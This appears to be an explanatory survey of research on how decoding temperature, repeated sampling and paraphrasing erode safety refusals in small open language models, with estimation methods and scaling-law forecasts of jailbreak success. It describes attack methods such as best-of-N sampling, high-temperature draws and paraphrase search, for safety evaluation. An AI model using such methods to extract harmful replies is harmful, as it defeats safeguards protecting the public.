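Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that samplers of this kind don't reach the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of computation. In their tests, Karan and Du's procedure behaved at high $\alpha$ much like a program that accepts a change whenever it makes the text more probable. *Power-SMC* (2026) aims at the same distribution by growing many texts in parallel, and reports speeds 7 to 40 times higher. Talwar and colleagues found a similar problem there.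 With 64 texts in parallel, the final ones had only six distinct openings among them. A simple form of best-of-N that periodically kept the most probable partial texts gave most of the same benefit. They also trained a model to match the sharpened distribution much more closely, but its gains over low-temperature sampling were noisy and depended on the model and the task.

It may be a good thing that practical samplers fall short of exact sharpening. In the earlier example of a perfect model of scientific abstracts, ten bad texts share a probability of one in a trillion. Squaring every probability gives the ten bad texts a total weight of $10^{-25}$ and all $2^{100}$ good ones a total of about $10^{-30}$. Exact sharpening with $\alpha=2$ would therefore return a bad text more than 99.99% of the time. A practical sampler will almost never return one, because it can only keep a text it has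 generated.

None of these experiments measured harmful output. In principle, whole-text sharpening could raise the probability of a harmful text that is unlikely in ordinary sampling, if each harmless alternative is even less likely. This is more likely to work for a stock phrase or slogan than for an original plan, because a model could word the plan in many ways.

### Refusals at higher temperatures

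*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of how decoding settings change the effect of safety training. According to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), the 2023 study showed that varying settings such as the temperature was enough to substantially raise the rate of harmful replies in safety-trained open models. Trying many settings also means drawing many replies, so some of the increase in such an attack can come from the extra draws.

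Results on later models are mixed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed between the five runs for 5–12% of requests at temperature 0, depending on the model, and for 13–24% at temperature 1. But full compliance was least common at temperature 1 (3.0% of replies), possibly because some replies were too incoherent to count. A higher temperature made the outcome less predictable without making the average reply more harmful. Many of the unstable cases were also fairly mild. Labels were unstable for 89% of requests for copyrighted text, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

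Temperature had a larger effect in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), which tested two small reasoning models with extra safety training. Harmful replies became more common as the temperature rose, and on a set of jailbreak prompts they increased sharply above 0.8. Looser top-k and top-p settings had a smaller effect in the same direction. Larsen used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, which may explain the difference.

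Howard and colleagues tested higher temperatures on seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters, using truncation to keep the text coherent. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they drew ten replies at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of the refusals persisted in a single draw. For 14.5–38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten replies was a coherent non-refusal. These figures don't measure how often the models produced harmful replies, because some of the prompts were harmless and refused by mistake, and a reply can avoid refusing without helping. Still, the models' safety training held up fairly well over one draw at this extreme temperature, but much less well over ten.

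Howard and colleagues also looked at prompts that got a harmless answer under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, between 0.72% and 1.40% of the sampled replies were harmful. They call this a low risk, which is reasonable for a person who asks once. At that rate, someone who automatically samples thousands of replies would collect dozens of harmful ones.

Refusals seem to be most vulnerable in their first few words. In one of the seven models, Qwen2.5-7B, 43% of the replies to refused prompts at temperature 2 differed from the greedy reply within the first four tokens. About half of those no longer began with any known refusal phrase. Howard and colleagues propose that a provider run greedy decoding first, return the refusal if there is one, and sample at high temperature only if there isn't. This raised the average share of refusals preserved to 98.3%. It doesn't protect against someone who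 has the weights, because they can run the model without the extra step.

### What a test at temperature zero measures

Repeated tests at temperature zero sometimes give different results, although repeatability is a reason to use that setting, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic CHAOS*. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition. On a busy server, that order can depend on which other requests the machine is processing. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything after that word may change. Rounding probably caused some of the changes Larsen saw at temperature zero, and the judge's inconsistency caused others.

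Apart from such accidents, a test at temperature zero checks exactly one reply per prompt. That is the right test for a product that always uses greedy decoding and gives users no way to change it, but it doesn't measure the harm probability $p$. If the "No" answer in the earlier four-answer example is a refusal and the three "Yes" answers are harmful, then $p=0.6$ and greedy decoding gives a harmful answer. If the three harmful answers were reworded so that each began with a different word, $p$ would still be 0.6. But the refusal's first word would now have a probability of 0.4, against 0.2 for each of the others, so greedy decoding would always give the refusal.

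This bias may often favor real refusals. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of the 91 greedy refusals Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of harmful requests began with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I". A stock opening concentrates its probability on a few tokens, while the openings of helpful answers can vary much more. The bias can instead favor the harmful reply if that is the one with the stock opening.

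Testing with greedy decoding can also hide faults that nearly every user will see. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model that writes 100-word stories and has a one in ten chance of misspelling each word. Greedy decoding would return a story with perfect spelling. Ordinary samples would contain ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 would contain none.

A model that refuses a request at temperature zero (greedy decoding) could still have a probability of 0.6, $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-9}$ of giving a harmful reply at a higher temperature, and only sampling can begin to distinguish these cases. Testers therefore need to sample at the settings users will have, including the highest temperature users can choose. Even at temperature 1, the results can differ greatly from those of greedy decoding. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and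 colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 replies to each request at that temperature and got harmful replies to many requests that the same models had refused under greedy decoding.

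## Asking a safety-trained model the same question ten thousand times

Angell and colleagues presented their repeated-sampling experiment at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without using a jailbreak, and drew 10,000 replies to each request from each model at temperature 1, or about 15.7 million replies in total. They also collected one greedy reply to each request for comparison.

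The requests come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for testing jailbreaks introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). They cover six kinds of content that all the major providers forbid, such as violence, disinformation and illegal goods. The benchmark includes only requests that leading models of the time refused and that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. A harmful reply in this experiment therefore shows that a model's refusals failed, not that anyone gained information they couldn't easily have found elsewhere.

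The judge was a small language model that Souly and colleagues trained to grade replies. It gives each reply a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and Angell and colleagues counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 replies at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
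| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who read only the greedy replies would have passed four of these models. Olmo-3-7B's 0.3% is a single request.

The two columns differ in both temperature and number of draws, so the higher temperature could explain part of the gap. But most of the increase comes from the extra draws, at least in the three models for which Angell and colleagues give an intermediate figure. With 100 draws at temperature 1, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 11% of a subset of 100 requests, Qwen2.5-7B to 17% and Phi-4 to 5%.

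In these figures, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 draws per request, and to more requests after that. A request with a 0.01 probability of a harmful reply on each draw will almost certainly produce one within 1,000 draws, while a request with a probability of $10^{-4}$ has only about a 10% chance of doing so. Qwen probably had more requests of the first kind and Llama more of the second. Llama is therefore safer against someone who asks a few times, but Qwen is safer against someone who asks 10,000 times, so a single safety score can't describe both cases.

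### Measuring a small probability with fewer draws

Even 10,000 draws give a poor estimate of a small probability. If exactly one of them is a hit, the 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from about $2.5\times10^{-6}$ to $5.6\times10^{-4}$, a factor of more than 200. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. It draws from a different model, called the proposal, that produces hits more often, and then corrects for the difference between the two models.

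Write $Q(y\mid x)$ for the proposal's probability of a reply to which the original model gives probability $\Pr(y\mid x)$. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $Q$ leaves the harm probability unchanged:

$$p=\sum_y \Pr(y\mid x)\,h(y)=\sum_y Q(y\mid x)\,\frac{\Pr(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\,h(y).$$

The right-hand side is an average over replies from the proposal. With $k$ such replies $y_1,\dots,y_k$, the estimate is

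$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\Pr(y_i\mid x)}{Q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

Each harmful reply sampled from the proposal model counts in proportion to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal model. This ratio is easy to compute, because each model's probability for a finished text is the product of its token probabilities. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful reply that the original can.

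Suppose $p=10^{-4}$ and the proposal makes every harmful reply 5,000 times as likely, so it gives a harmful reply half the time. About 250 of 500 draws will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is $250/5{,}000/500=10^{-4}$, with a typical error of around 4%. The same number of draws from the original model would contain no harmful replies about 95% of the time.

The ideal proposal would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original model. Every reply would then have a weight of exactly $p$, so one draw would be enough. But producing such replies by rejection filtering would require the large number of draws that importance sampling is meant to avoid.

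Angell and colleagues instead used an altered copy of each model that refuses less often. They blended it with the original to keep the two from differing too much, and used a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to alter it. This choice is delicate because small differences in token probabilities multiply over a text. If two models' probabilities differ by 5% at each of 200 tokens, all in the same direction, their probabilities for the whole text differ by a factor of about 17,000.

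Yang and colleagues describe a less visible failure, which they call under-coverage. Suppose half of the original model's probability of giving a harmful reply comes from a kind of reply that the proposal almost never produces. Most runs will then miss those replies and return about half the true value, with no sign that anything is missing. An occasional run will include one such reply with an enormous weight and return far too high a value.

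Angell and colleagues checked their importance sampling estimates against the 10,000 ordinary draws. The results agreed for most requests, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws. It could estimate a probability of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 draws. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful reply in the ordinary draws, so it supports the method only down to about $10^{-4}$. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, including one of $5\times10^{-12}$ for Phi-4, but these were not checked this way and are best read as "very small" rather than as precise values.

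The method also worked on harmless questions that can draw faulty answers. Angell and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20 leading questions for each of two faults: sycophancy, which is agreeing with users to please them, and hallucination, which is making up facts. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist, and a hallucinated reply gave it a Latin name and a home in the Indo-Pacific. A larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the replies for each fault and for coherence, so that gibberish would not count. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every number of draws. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer fault in both models.

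### Asking in other words

Estimates that required less compute made it practical to test many versions of each request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 paraphrases of every request, without instructing it to make them more effective. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four requests about biological risks, which left 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases.

Paraphrasing a request often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from $9.3\times10^{-7}$ with the original wording to 0.19 with the most effective paraphrase. For Llama-3.1-8B it rose from $1.3\times10^{-7}$ to 0.28, and for Qwen2.5-7B from $2\times10^{-4}$ to 0.45. A person who happened to choose the most effective paraphrase would see a harmful reply within a few tries.

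The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues therefore drew 100 ordinary replies to the original request and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The table shows how many requests got at least one harmful reply.

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase with the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
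| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

So the effect is not just noise in the estimates. With the right paraphrase, 100 draws did roughly as well as 10,000 draws with the original wording. Finding that paraphrase took 12,500 draws, 500 for each of 25 estimates. But skipping the estimates and trying every paraphrase 100 times would take only 2,500 draws and do at least as well as the right-hand column.

Some paraphrases change the request slightly. In one published pair, the original request is for a way to trick a shop into giving a refund, while the paraphrase leaves out the trick and is about how to proceed legally. Milder requests like this may account for some of the change in harm probability. But most of the published pairs are close in meaning, so milder wording probably doesn't fully explain a 100,000-fold change.

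Testers usually try one wording of each request, and these results suggest that the harm probability they measure may depend more on that wording than on the request. However, Angell and colleagues found that estimates for a sample of paraphrases predicted the worst cases among the rest fairly well.

### How many of the hits are real

All of these figures depend on a judge that graded millions of replies, and a very small error rate could produce much of the main result. Suppose a model always refused, but the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000. Each request would get one false alarm on average in 10,000 samples, and 63% of requests would get at least one. Qwen2.5-7B's measured figure is 63.9%. A false-alarm rate of 1.3 in 10,000 would give Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, and 2 in 100,000 would give Olmo-3-7B's 17.9%.

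The Olmo figure gives some reassurance about false alarms, because the same judge graded all five models. If false alarms fall evenly across requests, the judge can't have flagged more than about 2 in 100,000 of Olmo's harmless replies. At that rate, false alarms would affect only 18% of the requests to the other models, which could account for much of Phi-4's result but not the results for Qwen or the two Llamas. This assumes that all the models' replies are equally easy to judge. Rambling half-answers are harder to judge than flat refusals, and some models may write many more half-answers at temperature 1.

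Souly and colleagues validated the judge, but on far too few replies to measure a false-alarm rate as low as one in 10,000. They trained it on about 15,000 replies graded by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared it with human labellers on 1,361 replies. Its average error was 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, and replies that people rated completely harmless got an average score of 0.035. That was among the best results of the nine automatic judges they compared. But an average of 0.035 could come from many scores slightly above zero or from a few very high ones, so the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 5%. Even if all 1,361 replies had been harmless and the judge had flagged none, the test could only have ruled out false-alarm rates above about 0.2%. Ruling out a rate of $10^{-4}$ would take about 30,000 harmless replies with no false alarms.

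The most direct evidence on this judge's mistakes comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), in which people labelled 6,642 replies that the same StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5, nearly the same cut-off that Angell and colleagues used. The replies came from four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, through either repeated sampling of plain requests or jailbreak attacks. According to the paper's counts, the labellers found 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the flags were right. The paper's percentages are the other way round, with 78% harmful, but the counts are more likely to be correct because the paper also reports that the number of replies fell as the human harm rating rose. The labellers used a broad standard that counted partial compliance as harmful, even when the information was wrong.

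Even if only 22% of flagged replies were flagged correctly, more than 22% of the requests in Angell and colleagues' table may be real successes. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being right, a request with ten flagged replies would have a 92% chance of including at least one real hit. Judges' mistakes probably cluster on certain requests, which would make extra flags less informative. Requests with a single flag among 10,000 replies are the most doubtful, yet the headline figures count each one as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request for this reason.

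Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's replies. Comparing its estimates with 10,000 ordinary draws tests the sampling but not the judge's accuracy. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that automatic judges make errors, but they report no human check of the flagged replies. They print one reply that scored 0.75, in which Llama-3.1-8B agrees to give "general information" on how fake identity documents are made and warns that making them is illegal. The excerpt ends before the first step, so a reader can't tell whether the reply contained anything useful.

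### Similar experiments with other judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a smaller experiment of the same kind and did read some of the replies. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model, and drew 100 replies to each at temperature 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. They compared several ways of deciding which requests had succeeded.

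| How they judged the replies | Requests with a success in 100 draws |
|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase in the reply | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's grading instructions | 50% |
| Reading by hand | about 42% |

With one reply per request, the success rate had been zero by all three automatic methods. Repeated sampling did get harmful replies, since the check by hand removed only about a sixth of the successes that the Qwen3-30B judge had found. The check was informal, and Nguyen and colleagues say it relied on one author's subjective judgement. A judge's successes are also more likely to survive such a check at 100 draws than at 10,000, because each request has a hundredth as many chances of a false alarm. Even at 100 draws, a crude judge can do badly, as the top row of the table shows. Some of the replies without a refusal phrase were incoherent text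 that contained words from the request.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran a larger study with less random sampling, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They sent 5,694 prompts from the AIRBench safety benchmark to Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3n E4B, drawing five replies to each prompt at temperature 0.2 and then, in a separate run, 150. The share of replies that their judge classified as unsafe hardly changed, going from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen and staying at 0.63% for Gemma. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply doubled for Qwen, from 771 to 1,554, and more than tripled for Gemma, from 84 to 290.

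Five draws per prompt are enough to estimate how often a model fails overall, because the sampling errors average out over thousands of prompts, but too few to find out which prompts it can fail on. A company that reports only the average could sample each prompt many more times and find several times as many prompts that fail, with no change in its safety figures.

One author graded 200 of these replies without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with 81% of the judge's unsafe verdicts. That is far higher than the 22% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, though the two studies used different judges and different kinds of replies. The 81% may overstate agreement on the rarest failures. Most unsafe replies come from prompts that fail often, so a sample of 200 is weak evidence about prompts that fail once in 150 draws.

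Some indirect evidence suggests that those late failures are not random noise. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to rank the prompts that had not yet failed, using only the prompts' wording and the results of the first five draws. The riskiest tenth of Qwen's list contained 25% of the failures that the deeper run later found, and the riskiest tenth of Gemma's contained 19%. If the failures were randomly scattered false alarms, each tenth would have contained about 10%. But false alarms that cluster by topic could produce the same pattern.

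Together, these experiments are strong evidence that small safety-trained models will answer a sizeable share of plainly worded harmful requests if asked often enough. The exact shares at 10,000 draws are much less certain. They are more likely to be too high than too low, because false alarms affect them more than missed hits do over so many draws.

### Larger models and reasoning models

The largest of the five models that Angell and colleagues tested, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters, and all five are far weaker than the models most people now use. The experiment covered only single questions, with no follow-up, and none of the models wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering, as leading models now do. Reasoning could make harmful replies rarer by giving a model time to recover from an unlucky first few words, but it also gives the model more text in which to reason its way into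 complying. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their estimator to reasoning models and longer conversations, but the amount of computation required kept them from trying either.

No one appears to have published a comparable test on a leading commercial model. The closest is *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since replaced by newer models, measured how often varied prompts lead to excessively long replies, which are a problem of cost more than harm.

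Outsiders would find it hard to use these methods for harm on a commercial model. Angell and colleagues' form of importance sampling needs access to a model's internals, which companies don't give outsiders. Brute-force sampling needs only an account, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending harmful requests often got the researchers' accounts suspended. Suspensions also protect the model in practice, since a user blocked after 50 requests can't send ten thousand. Someone who has downloaded an open model faces no such limit.

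## How success grows with the number of attempts

Angell and colleagues generated 15.7 million replies to test five models over 10,000 attempts per request. Predicting the result from 100 attempts would save 99% of that work, but this is possible only if the success rate at $N$, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply in $N$ attempts, grows in a regular way. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) reports that, within 10,000 attempts, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 89% of requests and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%, and that success grew roughly as a power law.

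The power law concerns the failure rate, meaning the share of requests that still have no harmful reply after $N$ attempts. If $S(N)$ is the success rate at N, then

$$1-S(N)\approx C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

for some constants $C$ and $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.4$, doubling the number of attempts always leaves 76% of the failures, and a hundredfold increase leaves 16%.

### Why the average falls so slowly

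For a single request, the chance of failure is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially rather than as a power law, so doubling $N$ squares it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success ($p=0.01$), the chance of failure is 37% after 100 attempts, 13% after 200 and 0.004% after 1,000. Under a power law with $\alpha=0.4$ and the same 37% at 100 attempts, it would still be 28% after 200 attempts and 15% after 1,000.

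*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to differences between requests. For example, a set might contain three requests with harm probabilities of 0.1, 0.001 and $10^{-5}$. The table shows the chance that each request has still not produced a harmful reply.

| Attempts | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.001$ | $p=10^{-5}$ | Average |
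|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.9% | 99.999% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 90% | 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | about 0 | 0.005% | 90% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.005% | 0.002% |

Each request goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success fairly abruptly. The average failure rate declines gently because the three requests make this shift after very different numbers of attempts, and it falls sharply once the hardest request does too.

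With many requests, the ones still unbroken after $N$ attempts are roughly those with $p$ below $1/N$. So if the share of requests with $p$ below $x$ is proportional to $x^b$, the failure rate is proportional to $N^{-b}$. The exact version starts from a density of requests that behaves like $Cp^{\,b-1}$ near zero:

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,C p^{\,b-1}\,dp\;\approx\; C\int_0^\infty e^{-Np}p^{\,b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b},$$

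where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the implication also runs the other way, under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the density near zero must have this form. If harm probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, $b$ would be 1 and the failure rate exactly $1/(N+1)$. A slower decline needs $b$ below 1, which means that requests pile up ever more densely towards zero.

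Schaeffer and colleagues' best evidence comes from Meta's Llama 3 8B, the only one of the seven models in the original jailbreaking data whose failure rate fell faster than any power law. It was also the only one that gave a harmful reply to every request within the attempts allowed, so it had no pile-up of requests with success rates near zero. They also plotted individual requests and found the expected exponential curves, but this adds little. The standard estimator computes a request's whole curve from its total number of hits, and the result looks close to exponential whatever order the hits came in.

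This explanation leaves open why requests would be distributed this way. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people deliberately build benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers give more attention to results that form a neat power law. If they are right, the exponent partly reflects how people chose the requests.

### From a Beta distribution to a forecast

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that harm probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1 whose density is

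$$\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},\qquad B(\alpha,\beta)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha)\Gamma(\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how many requests lie near zero, and $\beta$ how many lie near one. Multiplying this density by $(1-p)^N$ merely replaces $\beta$ with $\beta+N$, so the average failure rate is a ratio of two Beta integrals:

$$1-S(N)=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

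The last step is easiest to see when $\alpha$ is a whole number. Then $\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)$ is $\Gamma(\beta+N)$ multiplied by $\alpha$ factors, each close to $N$ when $N$ is large. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already derived the formula for mathematics and programming problems, and Schaeffer and colleagues had it as a special case.

To use it, a tester makes $n$ attempts at each request, counts the hits, and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most probable. Requests with no hits matter most here. A request that fails 100 times might have a harm probability of 0.005 or of $10^{-9}$, and the fitted distribution allows for both. The tester can then anchor the forecast to the success rate already measured at $n$, which removes $\beta$:

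$$S(N)=1-\bigl[1-S(n)\bigr]\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose 60% of requests have produced a harmful reply by 100 attempts, and the fit gives $\alpha=0.4$. At 10,000 attempts the failure rate should be $0.4\times(1/100)^{0.4}$, or 0.063, so the predicted success rate is about 94%. The result depends heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.2$ the prediction is 84%, and with $\alpha=0.8$ it is 99%. The last few requests are expensive: at $\alpha=0.4$, reaching 95% would take about 18,000 attempts per request, and reaching 99% about a million. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that risk grows quickly when $\alpha$ is small. For a given starting point, their formula implies the opposite.)

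### How well the forecasts did

The test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Feng and colleagues ran three automated attack methods against two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. HarmBench's own classifier and GPT-4.1-mini each labeled the replies, so GPT-4.1-mini graded some of its own. For each of the twelve combinations of method, model and judge, they made 10,000 attempts at every request. They then used 100 of these, picked at random, to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts.

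SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for a simple baseline. The table gives the results for the original best-of-N method, where the baseline did worst.

| Model and judge | Actual success at 1,000 | Baseline | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
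| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench classifier | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |

The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes each request's true hit rate equals its observed rate. It therefore predicts that a request with no hits in 100 attempts will never succeed, so its forecast can't exceed the share of requests that have already succeeded. The average error also includes combinations with little left to predict, such as one where every request had succeeded by 1,000 attempts.

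In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had earlier compared a similar Beta fit with stronger alternatives, on harmful requests as well as mathematics and programming. The Beta fit was the most accurate. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the early results worked badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues' own fitting method underestimated success at large $N$ because it put too much weight near zero.

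Extrapolating along a straight line on log-log axes can give the wrong answer even with perfect data. Suppose the failure rate after $N$ attempts is $0.9/N+0.1/N^{0.2}$. It falls from 100% at 1 attempt to 15% at 10, and a line through those two points predicts 0.06% at 10,000 attempts. The actual rate is 1.6%, nearly all of it from the second term, which falls more slowly. Kazdan and colleagues recommend spending most of the attempts on requests that have rarely or never succeeded, since the easy ones are almost no help in predicting the failure rate at large $N$.

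Feng and colleagues also found that the better of two attack methods can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's classifier as judge, the original best-of-N method did worse on a single attempt than a model trained to write attacks, but was ahead by 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, best-of-N had reached 93% and the trained attacker 75%. The fitted distributions imply average single-attempt success of about 15% for best-of-N and 27% for the trained attacker, but $\alpha$ is 0.37 for best-of-N and only 0.16 for the trained attacker. The trained attacker succeeded almost at once on some requests and made little progress on the rest, so more attempts helped it less.

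Nguyen and colleagues saw an even larger reversal between two other attacks on an older model. One attack led the other by 32 points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 after they changed the number of attempts allowed. They had also reorganised one of the searches, so the number of attempts may not fully explain the reversal. Still, rankings of attacks, like rankings of models, should state the $N$ used.

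The formula can also estimate how many attempts are needed to reach a target success rate. For the best-of-N method on Llama-3.1-8B, SABER predicted that 95% success would take 466 attempts, and it took 484. This was the closest of three published examples; the other two predictions were 382 attempts against an actual 320, and 197 against 223. All three forecasts used data from 200 attempts, so they extrapolated to at most 2.4 times that number, while the main test extrapolated to ten times the number in its data. The earlier extrapolation from 100 attempts to 10,000 goes further than any that Feng and colleagues checked.

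### A drifting exponent

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) did check a jump of that size and concluded that there is no fixed exponent. The experiment used 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests on two safety-trained Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The measured exponent started at about 0.1 for two attempts, passed 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and showed no sign of levelling off.

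Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one in which the logarithm of $p$ follows a bell curve across requests. Fewer requests then have a $p$ extremely close to zero, so the failure rate falls more and more steeply as $N$ grows. Beyond 100 attempts, Biroli's predictions of the failure rate were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, while those from Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution were off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller model and about 2 on the larger one. This comparison somewhat favors Biroli's law because it was fitted to 30,000 replies per request, far more than a tester trying to save money would collect.

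If the exponent rises, a forecast with a fixed $\alpha$ will predict too little success. Feng and colleagues report a bias in that direction. At 1,000 attempts, nine of their twelve predictions were too low and two were too high. When the failure rate is a few per cent, even a twofold error in it changes the success rate by only a few points. The bias matters much more when estimating how many attempts the hardest requests will take to succeed.

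There is a related dispute about what happens at very large $N$. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive a failure rate of the form

$$1-S(N)\sim C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}.$$

If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and the power law continues forever. If a strong attack gives even the safest request some minimum probability of harm, $\mu$ is positive and the decline eventually becomes exponential. This change to exponential decline has been reported for a small Llama model under attack, but not for a stronger OpenAI model.

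Biroli attributes the bend to short lists of requests. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once only that request is left, the average must fall exponentially, as in the last row of the three-request table. When Biroli recomputed the curve for random subsets, the bend came later for larger subsets. This is good evidence that the short list caused the bend in the Qwen data, though it can't exclude a real minimum in other models.

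### Requests that never succeed

A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100%. In practice a filter outside the model or a decoding rule can make harmful replies to some requests impossible. If a share $\pi$ of requests has $p$ of exactly zero, Feng and colleagues adjust the law to

$$S(N)=(1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}N^{-\alpha}\right),$$

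which levels off at $1-\pi$. In the earlier example, suppose 20% of the requests are unbreakable, which is half of those still failing at 100 attempts. Keeping $\alpha=0.4$ for the others, success at 10,000 attempts would be 77% instead of 94%.

A hundred attempts are too few to show which forecast to believe. A request with $p=10^{-5}$ has only a one in a thousand chance of succeeding in that many, so it looks the same as one that can never succeed. In Biroli's experiment, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded in 10,000 attempts under the stricter labels. Each of those probably has a harm probability below about $3\times10^{-4}$, but some may still succeed within 100,000 attempts.

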